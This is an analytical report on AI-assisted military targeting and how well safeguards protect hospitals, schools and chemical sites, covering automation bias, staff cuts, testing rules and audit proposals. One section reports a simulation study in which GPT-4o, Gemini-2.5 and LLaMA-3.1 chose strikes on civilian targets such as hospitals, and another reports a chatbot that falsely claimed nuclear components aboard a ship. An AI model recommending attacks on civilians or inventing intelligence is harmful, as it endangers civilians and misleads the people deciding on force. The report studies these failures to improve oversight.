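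The weapon might also spare a lawful target by mistake, for example because a red logo on a lorry looks like a red cross. This risk is worth accepting for most fixed targets, because the attacker can return the next day and nobody can undo a strike on a hospital. It is harder to accept when the target is a missile launcher about to fire at a city. No public test seems to show how often such a weapon would miss a real emblem or wrongly hold fire.

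### What a building's outside can reveal

Scholz and Galliott's idea could in principle extend from emblems to the protected buildings. But hospitals have no fixed shape, unlike the red cross, which states chose because its shape is easy to recognise.

Some sites look distinctive. A nuclear power station usually has large containment buildings and heavy electrical equipment, and often cooling towers. A big hospital may have a helipad and an ambulance bay. But a small clinic in a former office looks like an office. A tank that holds ammonia can resemble one that holds cooking gas, and chlorine cylinders inside a warehouse can't be seen from outside.

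At the Minab compound, the school was easier to recognise than the medical clinic because it had murals and a playground. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that satellite images show additional walls separating the clinic from the surrounding buildings in 2022. An analyst could infer from the new walls that something had changed, but not that the building treated patients, since the walls could just as well enclose a weapons store. It is unclear whether anyone at the clinic was hurt.

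Activity can help identify a site when its appearance doesn't. Children arrive at a school in the morning, and ambulances come to a clinic at all hours. Observing this requires repeated images or a drone that stays overhead, and the patterns depend on local habits. Saturday is a school day in Iran, for example, so software trained on American schools might wrongly predict that a school there would be empty that day. A school during the holidays or a clinic that treats patients underground may show no activity.

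Recognition software can also learn errors from its training data, which consists of images that people have already labelled. If those labels come from an outdated target database, the software may learn that a building with murals and a football pitch is a naval facility. It would then repeat the database's error while appearing to confirm it independently. Maps and business listings provide a more independent check because people outside the military made them for other purposes.

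### How accurate is recognition?

The best-known figures for Maven are old, from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), which Air Force Times also carried, repeated these figures after the Minab strike.

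Recognition software has improved greatly since then, so the figures are a poor guide to Maven today. No newer official accuracy figure appears to be public. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, says that even basic information about how effective and safe the Pentagon's AI systems are is often hidden from Congress and the public. It also questions whether the Pentagon itself has the data to monitor these systems, because many are proprietary.

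Figures from Ukraine are more recent but no easier to interpret. The 70% identification rate for the Avengers software comes from the defence ministry, which has a reason to present the software well. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. The two figures may describe different software in different conditions, and neither measures how often the software marks something harmless as a target.

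That missing number matters most for protected sites. A program can miss a tank, which helps the enemy, or mark a school bus as a tank, which endangers children. A single accuracy figure combines the two errors. For software meant to hold fire, the dangerous error is failing to recognise a hospital, and none of the published figures measure this. Camouflage makes tanks harder to find, while many hospitals are marked so that attackers will recognise them. The software could therefore perform better on large, marked hospitals than these figures suggest, but it could easily perform worse on clinics in ordinary buildings.

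### Would a language model hold fire?

Recognising a hospital only helps if the system then spares it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested this with three general-purpose language models that had no special military training: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google DeepMind's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1.

In each simulation, the same model played all six fictional countries in a 14-turn air conflict. Every turn, each country chose three actions from a list of 30, and another program summarised the results for the next turn. Half the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets, which serve both civilians and the military, such as a port or a power facility. The rest included diplomacy and cyber operations. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten each set in the South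 China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

Every civilian and dual-use target had a fixed harm score, based on the average deaths in three real attacks from the past ten years. A hospital scored 210 and a power facility 10. Drinkall counted the strikes in each simulation and averaged the harm scores for strikes on civilian and dual-use targets.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
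| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | about 67% | about 33% | about 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average harm score, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average harm score, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

All three models sometimes attacked civilian targets, and the average harm score rose as the conflict went on. The choice of model mattered more than the region. Only LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 had a statistically significant difference in their number of civilian strikes. The models hardly differed in how often they struck dual-use targets.

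Civilian strikes made up a smaller share of individual choices than the first row suggests. Each simulation involved 252 choices (six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns), so civilian strikes were about 1.4% of choices for LLaMA-3.1 and 0.4% for Gemini-2.5. Without a further check, even the lower rate would be far too high for an adviser that makes hundreds of suggestions a day.

The average harm score can fall even as more people die. Nine strikes on power facilities and one on a hospital give an average of 30, but ten more strikes on power facilities would lower it to 20. The score for a power facility also reflects people killed in the attack, not hospital patients who die later without electricity. The list of targets includes no nuclear plant or chemical store, so the test doesn't measure whether a model would recognise the special danger of hitting one.

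Drinkall acknowledges that the study may have encouraged aggression by making half the available actions strikes, and that it did not compare the models with human officers. The models also acted as governments with the power to attack, whereas the Pentagon describes Maven's language models as helping the people who make decisions. The study did not test Claude or Grok, the models reported in Maven, and newer models have replaced the three it did test, so the exact rates are out of date. The study's lasting value is its method, which a military could rerun on any model before using it. The result for LLaMA-3.1 still deserves a follow-up because Scale AI adapted a related model, LLaMA 3, for American military planning, and the adaptation may have made that model more or less careful.

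The simulation also gave the models correct labels, so when one of them chose to bomb the "Civilian Hospital", it had the information it needed to hold fire. A model that made no errors on this test could still recommend striking the Minab school, because the record listed it as a military facility.

Language models can also introduce false labels. Torpey describes how a special operations analyst used a chatbot that wrongly reported nuclear weapon components aboard a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran. The US military nearly boarded the ship. A similar program checking targets might produce a false reason to spare a building, which would usually do little harm, or a false reason to attack one. Staff can guard against the second mistake by requiring the program to cite the original image or report behind each claim, and by having someone open that source before the strike.

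## Can human reviewers catch errors at the speed of AI targeting?

Armed forces that use AI to propose targets usually promise that a person will approve every strike. That approval protects a hospital or chemical store only if the reviewer has time to find a mistake and is inclined to look for one.

### Minutes per target

Nobody has published how many people reviewed targets for the American campaign in Iran, but an earlier figure allows a rough estimate of the time they had. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift, they would have a total of 14,400 minutes a day.

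| Period in Iran | Targets a day | Minutes per target with 20 reviewers | Minutes per target with 200 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 1,000 | 14 | 144 |
| First four days, average | 500 | 29 | 288 |
| First 38 days, average | about 340 | 42 | about 420 |

These figures assume that one person reviews each target and does nothing else. If four people in turn check the target's identity, the no-strike list, the collateral damage estimate and the strike's legality, a staff of 20 would have less than four minutes for each check on the first day. Final approval allows even less time per target because fewer people have the authority to give it. A single commander who approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleeping would have 86 seconds for each.

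The first day was probably less hurried than this, since analysts can prepare fixed targets months before a war. But early checks go out of date, and staff finalised the first-day list only in the last days of February.

In fourteen minutes, a reviewer can compare a record with a recent image and look the building up on a commercial map, which might have revealed the school at Minab. That is probably not enough time to find out whether a warehouse holds chlorine, because the reviewer may have to ask another agency and wait for an answer.

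### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The most disputed claim about review times concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that links intelligence about people in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that early in the war the army let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, only to make sure the target was a man. The officers knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

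If that error rate applied to the whole list, 3,700 people on it would have been marked by mistake. Checking each person's sex would reveal the mistake if the person was a woman, but not if he was a man with the same name as a militant.

Twenty analysts could review all 37,000 names in a day at 20 seconds each, but would need 26 days at ten minutes each. Yet the number of targets doesn't fully explain why reviews were so short. An officer quoted by Space War handled "dozens of them every day", and 90 reviews of 20 seconds each take only half an hour. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests the reasons were a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue.

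The Israeli military rejects the officers' account. The IDF told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) adds that an analyst must assess the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The same rules apply to Habsora ("the Gospel"), a tool that suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to investigate. Habsora is more relevant than Lavender to sensitive sites, but the public allegations about 20-second reviews concern Lavender.

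Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing The Washington Post, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders chose to accept. However, the IDF describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did in particular weeks, so both accounts could be accurate. The IDF's statements give no review times. The accounts of six insiders make it likely that some reviews were this short, but cannot establish how common they were.

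### Why people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). In a reported example of the second, CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence about Minab.

Few experiments have tested automation bias on military personnel. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran one with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy, West Point. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under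 and had some university education.

| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same error, share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is the most useful for judging a safeguard. Its figures are adjusted for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. They imply that about one wrong suggestion in 12 would mislead a cadet, compared with more than one in six for the public. Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment did not test that directly.

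Officers reviewing real targets would probably do worse than the cadets. The cadets gave their own answer before they received advice, whereas an officer working through a list of recommendations sees the software's answer first. In the easier rounds, the cadets could also compare the aircraft with a guide, but an officer has no guide to what is inside a warehouse. The experiment did not measure errors of omission, which matter most when the software has failed to flag a hospital or an ammonia tank.

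Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now", but that it suggested training could reduce automation bias. A cheaper measure would be to hide the software's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded an independent judgement. That would slow the work, so a command in a hurry might not want it.

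### Do people distrust fallible machines?

The cadets were more sceptical of an adviser, whether human or AI, when the researchers described it as still in testing. They changed their answers in 4.6% of those trials, compared with 8.5% when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and trained. An officer whose superiors present a targeting system as proven will therefore probably question it less.

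The table's figures of about 45%, which appear to show much stronger distrust, probably overstate what Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets completing five easier rounds each would have produced about 524 AI trials. The researchers count 516, so they seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to reject. For the same reason, the 8.3% may be too low, since some cadets had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI gave it. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

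There is better evidence that people watch a machine more closely when they know it makes mistakes. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias when an aid was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software can therefore make its human reviewers less effective. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and wary reviewers catch 80 of the errors. An improved version gets only 20 wrong, but its reviewers have learned to trust it and catch just four. The software now makes a fifth as many errors, but the number that get past review falls only from 20 to 16.

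Reviewers may not improve steadily with training either. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an earlier study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI tended to rely on it too much, while those with the most knowledge were better at judging when to rely on it. If officers behave similarly, a short introductory course could make them trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors.

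Researchers disagree about which bias caused one of the best-known targeting errors. Crootof writes that the crew of the USS Vincennes trusted a misleading icon, but Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. The US Navy's inquiry found that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. The crew may have believed one thing on their screens and ignored another, so simply telling them to trust the machine more, or less, would not have been enough.

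### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Experiments cannot show whether AI raises or lowers civilian deaths in a war. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, looked for an answer in Somalia, where US forces began using Maven's image recognition in December 2017. The study, a joint project of Airwars and The Intercept, compares Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives these figures from it, from which the deaths per strike follow:

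| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 extra deaths. The other 19 came from more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weaker evidence, because it compares roughly nine strikes with about 31 and could easily be due to chance.

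Other things changed besides Maven. In March 2017 President Trump declared Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner told Democracy Now! that this lowered the standard for a strike from near certainty that no civilians would be harmed to reasonable certainty. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The looser rules were in force for about nine months before Maven, so comparing those months with the following two years would separate the causes somewhat better, though the sample would still be small.

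The death counts are uncertain as well. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007. The study's minimum for four of those years alone is 104, so its count probably includes strikes that Airwars attributes to the United States with less confidence.

The largest gap in the evidence is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so outsiders cannot compare those strikes with the rest. According to Airwars, CENTCOM's chief technology officer said publicly that Maven had helped identify the targets of strikes in Iraq in February 2024. But The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that CENTCOM later said it "did not know".

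The study therefore cannot show that Maven caused more deaths. It is better evidence against the claim that introducing AI brought an obvious fall in civilian harm, although looser rules could have hidden a real improvement. Palantir responded that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somalia figures neither support nor refute that claim.

### Does AI free people to check?

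The IDF argues that software lets analysts spend less time gathering and organising information and more time verifying it. This is plausible, because an analyst who no longer has to search five databases by hand has more time to check whether a building is still a barracks.

AI can also speed up the checking. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence developed an AI assistant that analyses information about civilians in an area of operations. In an Army exercise, it cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97%, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). At that rate, a ten-hour assessment would take 18 minutes. That would help most at sensitive sites, where someone has to consider hospitals, water supplies and power lines beyond the target. But the published result doesn't cover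 the accuracy of the assessments.

Commanders decide how to use the time AI saves. Suppose a command's staff have 1,000 working hours a day and need ten hours to prepare each target, so they can prepare 100 targets a day. If AI cuts the preparation to one hour, they can still prepare 100 and spend nine more hours checking each one, or prepare 1,000 and have no time left over. Judging by the tenfold increase in pace that CSIS describes, commanders in the Iran campaign seem to have used most of the time saved to strike more targets.

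### Civilian-protection staff

Someone who has to produce a long target list by morning has little reason to look for mistakes in it. In August 2022, after press investigations into botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon adopted a plan to employ people to find such mistakes. According to Just Security, the Pentagon put teams at the regional commands to study the civilian surroundings and assess reports of harm. ProPublica describes a plan to embed specialists in targeting teams. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, established in 2023 and required by law, supported them with training and analysis.

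The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025. The Army had restarted a school for red teams, independent groups that challenge planners' assumptions and help them avoid misidentifying targets. The Joint Special Operations Command had added training on cognitive bias to its mission rehearsals. A database of civilian harm was due to open that October.

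The programme had problems before the cuts. Fourteen parts of the Pentagon told the inspector general that they had trouble hiring and training qualified staff, and the steering committee did not say who was responsible for each action until December 2024. There also seems to be no public count of how many mistaken strikes the specialists prevented, so the case for them rests more on what they were meant to do than on results.

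In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked senior commanders whether to cut 65% of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington or end the programme. Nine commanders chose the 65% cut, which preserved the most, according to The Advocate. Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that in March officials told staff at the Pentagon's policy office for civilian harm that their office and the center would close. The center survived because closing it requires the approval of Congress, but its staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. CENTCOM's team shrank from ten people to one. Former personnel told ProPublica that about 90% of the whole mission was gone, although CENTCOM refilled "a handful" of posts to help with the Iran campaign.

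In the first 38 days of that campaign, one specialist working 12 hours a day would have had about two minutes per target, and a team of ten would have had 21 minutes. These teams were never meant to review every target, but one person would struggle to review even a sample.

The cuts also made it harder to learn from mistakes. The Army stopped funding the database before it opened. In May 2026 Admiral Cooper, the CENTCOM commander, said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept reports that Cooper knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from the use of 13,629 munitions, while Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. Not every incident was necessarily an American error, but nobody can tell which ones were without an investigation.

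The Defense Department's inspector general warned that the Pentagon may not be complying with its own legally required policy on civilian harm. The under secretary for policy replied that reviews were under way but did not agree that the Pentagon needed a plan to ensure compliance. The Joint Staff said the Pentagon was still meeting its legal duties.

Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the backlash had raised the prospect of a partial restoration. More staff would help only if commanders let them see targeting work. A defence official told The Intercept that the center was "boxed out" when it tried to examine the 2025 strikes in Yemen, and officials say it may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

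## How reliable must the safeguards be, and how could that be shown?

Every safeguard misses some targeting errors. The risk to a hospital or a chemical store depends on how often all the safeguards miss the same error. Armed forces publish almost no figures on this, but a simple model shows how the miss rates combine and which improvements would help most.

### How many errors would get through?

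Suppose a force has N targets, and a share q of them are really protected sites that its records wrongly list as military. A program compares every target with the no-strike list. The list includes a share c of those protected sites, and the program matches a listed site to its target with probability m. Human reviewers then catch a share r of the errors that the program missed. This gives:

expected wrongful strikes = N × q × (1 − c × m) × (1 − r)

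N is about 13,500 for a campaign as large as the American one in Iran. The values of q, c, m and r used here are invented. If q is 0.5%, the target list contains about 68 protected sites. With c = 0.9 and m = 0.95, the program stops 85.5% of the strikes on them and misses about ten. If r = 0.8, reviewers catch about eight of those ten, and about two wrongful strikes go ahead.

The formula multiplies the miss rates, which is correct only if the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons. At Minab, several checks relied on the same outdated record. Suppose a fifth of the wrong entries, 13.5 on average, rest on an outdated record that defeats every safeguard. The safeguards still work on the other 54, missing between one and two of them. The total is now about 15 wrongful strikes, although the list, the program and the reviewers are as good as before.

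The extra 13 strikes are the cost of a common-cause failure like the one behind the Belgrade embassy bombing. Such a failure also changes which repairs are worth making:

| Invented case | Expected wrongful strikes |
|---|---|
| All safeguards fail independently | 2.0 |
| A fifth of wrong entries defeat every layer | 15.1 |
| As above, but reviewers catch 90% instead of 80% | 14.3 |
| As above, but the list covers 99% of protected sites instead of 90% | 14.1 |
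| As above, but only a tenth of wrong entries defeat every layer | 8.5 |

Better reviewers and a fuller list barely help in the third and fourth cases, because neither affects the 13.5 errors that the layers share. A force in this position would gain more from correcting old records or adding one check that uses a different source, such as a commercial map.

### The price of caution

A cautious checker also stops strikes on lawful targets. Suppose 5 of 1,000 targets are protected sites, and a program catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags about 55 targets, of which about 5 are protected sites. Most of its flags are wrong, even though it is 95% accurate on both kinds of target, because lawful targets are far more common.

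Reviewing 55 flags at half an hour each would take 27.5 hours, or a little over two 12-hour shifts, which seems manageable for 1,000 targets. The bigger danger is that reviewers who keep finding ten false alarms for every real one will start to dismiss them all. If they wrongly dismiss a fifth of the correct flags, the actual catch rate falls from 95% to 76%.

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would leave about 15 flags, and a third of them would be correct. Software that flags fewer lawful targets usually misses more protected sites, unless it gets better information. So the best way to reduce false alarms is probably to give the software a second source of information rather than make it less sensitive.

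### Why average accuracy is not enough

A checker that classifies 99.9% of sites correctly could still miss every chlorine store if ten in every 10,000 sites are chlorine stores. The accuracy figure gives every site equal weight, even though a strike on a chlorine store can kill far more people than one on an ordinary warehouse.

Suppose that ten of the 13,500 targets are chemical stores recorded as something else. Safeguards that miss 2.9% of errors, as in the first case, would leave about a 25% chance of hitting at least one of them during the campaign. If a fifth of the records also get past every layer, the chance rises to about 92%. To keep the chance at 1%, the safeguards could miss only one such entry in 1,000. The real risk may be higher than these invented figures suggest, because the published no-strike codes leave out chemical plants and the list may therefore cover very few of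 them.

Expected deaths alone would justify a stricter standard for these sites. Another reason is that a force cannot responsibly use trial and error to improve the safeguards around a running reactor, since the first failure might force people in several countries to leave their homes. When errors are frequent and limited, such as wrongful strikes on three small clinics, its staff can look for the common fault and correct it.

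A bill by US Senator Elissa Slotkin would set a different benchmark by requiring AI systems that use force to make no more errors than trained human operators, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). That is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't account for the number of targets. A system that matches the human error rate but handles ten times as many targets makes ten times as many mistakes. The comparison also does little to detect common-cause failure, because people and software that rely on the same false record will make the same mistake.

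### What tests can and cannot prove

If a safeguard fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000 and n is 30,000, that chance is about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 30,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. More generally, if there are no failures in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. A single failure raises that bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

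The trials also have to be independent and realistic. Thirty thousand pictures of the same ten hospitals amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent trials, because a program that recognises a building once will probably recognise it again. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, according to Air Force Times. Each software update also makes earlier trials weaker evidence about the version in use.

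A faulty program can also pass a test if the answer key is wrong. Testers need to know what each building really is, and they may take that from the target database. A program that called the Minab school a naval facility would have matched the database and passed.

Testing each layer separately would take far fewer trials, but the tester would have to prove that the layers fail independently. Three hundred trials without a miss would suggest that the list check misses fewer than 1 in 100 errors, and another 300 would suggest the same for the reviewers. If the layers do fail independently, the tester can multiply the two rates to get 1 in 10,000 after only 600 trials.

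War doesn't provide enough trials either. If Minab had been the only mistake in 13,500 strikes, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would still be about 1 in 2,800. Nobody can show that it was the only one, because the US military has investigated so few of the reported incidents.

### The American testing rules

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is the current version of the main American policy on testing autonomous weapons. It requires realistic tests against an enemy who takes countermeasures. If a weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get input from an operator. After an update, testers must check that critical safety features still work.

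Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before units receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs are in both groups. The reviewers must verify that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets", a category that would include a hospital. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

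The directive sets no maximum error rate. Officials must reduce the probability and consequences of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which does not require the lowest possible risk. The directive ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended attack. That supports stricter tests for weapons used near chemical stores, but officials decide how much stricter. One under secretary is responsible for research priorities that include setting minimum reliability thresholds, but none appear to be public.

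An error like the one at Minab might not count as a failure under these rules. The directive defines an unintended engagement mainly as the use of force against something that commanders or operators did not intend to target, and at Minab the missiles hit the building that planners had chosen. A weapon can pass every test of whether it does what its operator intends and still destroy a school if the operator is wrong about what the building is.

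Decision-support systems are a larger gap. The directive covers only weapon systems, which probably leaves out much of what Maven does. The boundary is unclear because software that cues targets to operators can count as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review anyway. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The House version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change".

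It is also hard to tell how much the senior review has been used. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, confirmed before the 2023 revision that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. In October 2023, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*.

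On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, and warned that an adversary might trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems (Gallego, 2026). Annual reviews seem reasonable for software that changes this quickly, provided that the Pentagon doesn't shorten the tests to fit the schedule.

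### Planted errors and independent checks

Nobody can run 30,000 realistic strikes as a test, so it is more practical to measure each part of the model and look hard for faults that the parts share.

Supervisors can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting some. They take a real hospital, falsely record it as a barracks and put it in the queue without telling the reviewers. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. That is precise enough to compare two shifts, or to see whether reviewers miss more errors when they work faster.

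The false record should be in every database the reviewers normally use, because otherwise the test cannot detect a common-cause failure. Since no database would then show the error, supervisors should run the test on a separate training copy, so that no planted hospital can be passed to a weapon. Reviewers may be more careful in an exercise than on the tenth day of a war, which would make the results too optimistic.

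Planted errors measure how well people catch mistakes. To estimate how many mistakes there are, a command could draw 1,000 target records at random and have a separate team check each against fresh images, maps and business listings. If five are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 0.2% and 1.2%. The team should also record whether the no-strike list contains the same error, which would give a first estimate of how often one fault gets past several safeguards.

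The sample has to be random, because analysts who choose which records to recheck will tend to pick those that already look doubtful, and the Minab record looked consistent. The method is weakest for chemical stores, since maps and photographs might not show what is in a warehouse. Checkers could ask for a second source on a sample of industrial buildings. This would be slow, but much more manageable for 50 buildings than for the whole list.

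### Logs, and a strike in Iraq

In February 2024, strikes that CENTCOM's chief technology officer linked to Maven hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in one night. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian that night and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence.

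A military spokesperson first denied any sign of AI in the targeting process, then said there was "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer had described, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The denial is therefore weak evidence that AI played no part. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they had not examined the technology used to choose targets, so investigators may never have checked whether AI was involved.

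Strikes the same night reportedly killed up to five medical workers from an Iraqi militia force and damaged a field hospital. If the military cannot say whether AI helped choose a car as a target, it probably could not say whether AI played a part in the damage to the hospital either.

A log would fix this cheaply. It should record each target's source and the source's age, the software version that handled the target, what the reviewer saw, how long the reviewer spent on it, and any warning that someone overrode. Some of this information already exists. According to Airwars, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency puts a standard label on intelligence it produces with AI, but the label helps investigators only if someone keeps it with the target's file.

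Without such records, the public may learn of AI's role only by chance. Maven's part in the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi became public in 2026, through a journalist's book. By then the Pentagon had done a second review of the claim that the raid killed civilians, but Shabibi writes that it never released the results.

Several bills in Congress would require better records. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would make the military keep records of targeting decisions, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require audit mechanisms for the most consequential uses of AI. The Senate's defence bill would set up a repository of failures in autonomous weapons and military AI. But Just Security points out that the proposals barely specify what information staff must keep to reconstruct a decision, and that few specifically require reports of civilian harm. A repository of software faults could leave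 out Minab if the software worked correctly but the record it displayed was false.

### Outside audit

A command that checks itself has reasons to stop looking for errors once the numbers are good enough. Outside auditors would have fewer such reasons, but they need access. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said he did not have enough detail to know whether a person approves every strike, and that he was not seeking that detail. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its own testing of major weapons systems. Congress did use the defence act for 2026 to require a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, according to LawAI, an American legal research institute.

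*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Based on the error model, lawmakers could usefully ask how many target records were wrong in the last random check, how many of those errors also appeared in the no-strike list, what share of planted errors reviewers caught, and whether that share fell as the pace rose. If officials had no such figures, the military would not know how reliable its safeguards were.

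An audit only helps if someone acts on its findings. Congress's auditors described the weaknesses of the target database in 2020, and the database still listed a school as a naval facility in 2026. Lawmakers could set a deadline for fixing each problem auditors find and withhold funding for faster targeting tools until the Pentagon has fixed it.

### A mandatory pause

Brian Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), proposes automatically suspending the AI system in comparable missions when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm. An independent team would review the data and the approval process, and the government would have to explain the system's role publicly. Hudson borrows the idea from software companies that set an "error budget", an agreed level of failure beyond which engineers release nothing new until they have found the problem. The Red Cross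 has similarly recommended that armed forces retest or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their safety or reliability.

The rule for when to pause the system would need careful wording. In the hypothetical case with 15 wrongful strikes in 38 days, a pause after every one would stop the system about every two and a half days. A rule limited to strikes that kill many civilians or hit a hospital, a school or a hazardous plant would be easier to follow. Someone outside the command would have to judge the evidence, because the command has a reason to deny responsibility and the enemy has a reason to invent incidents.

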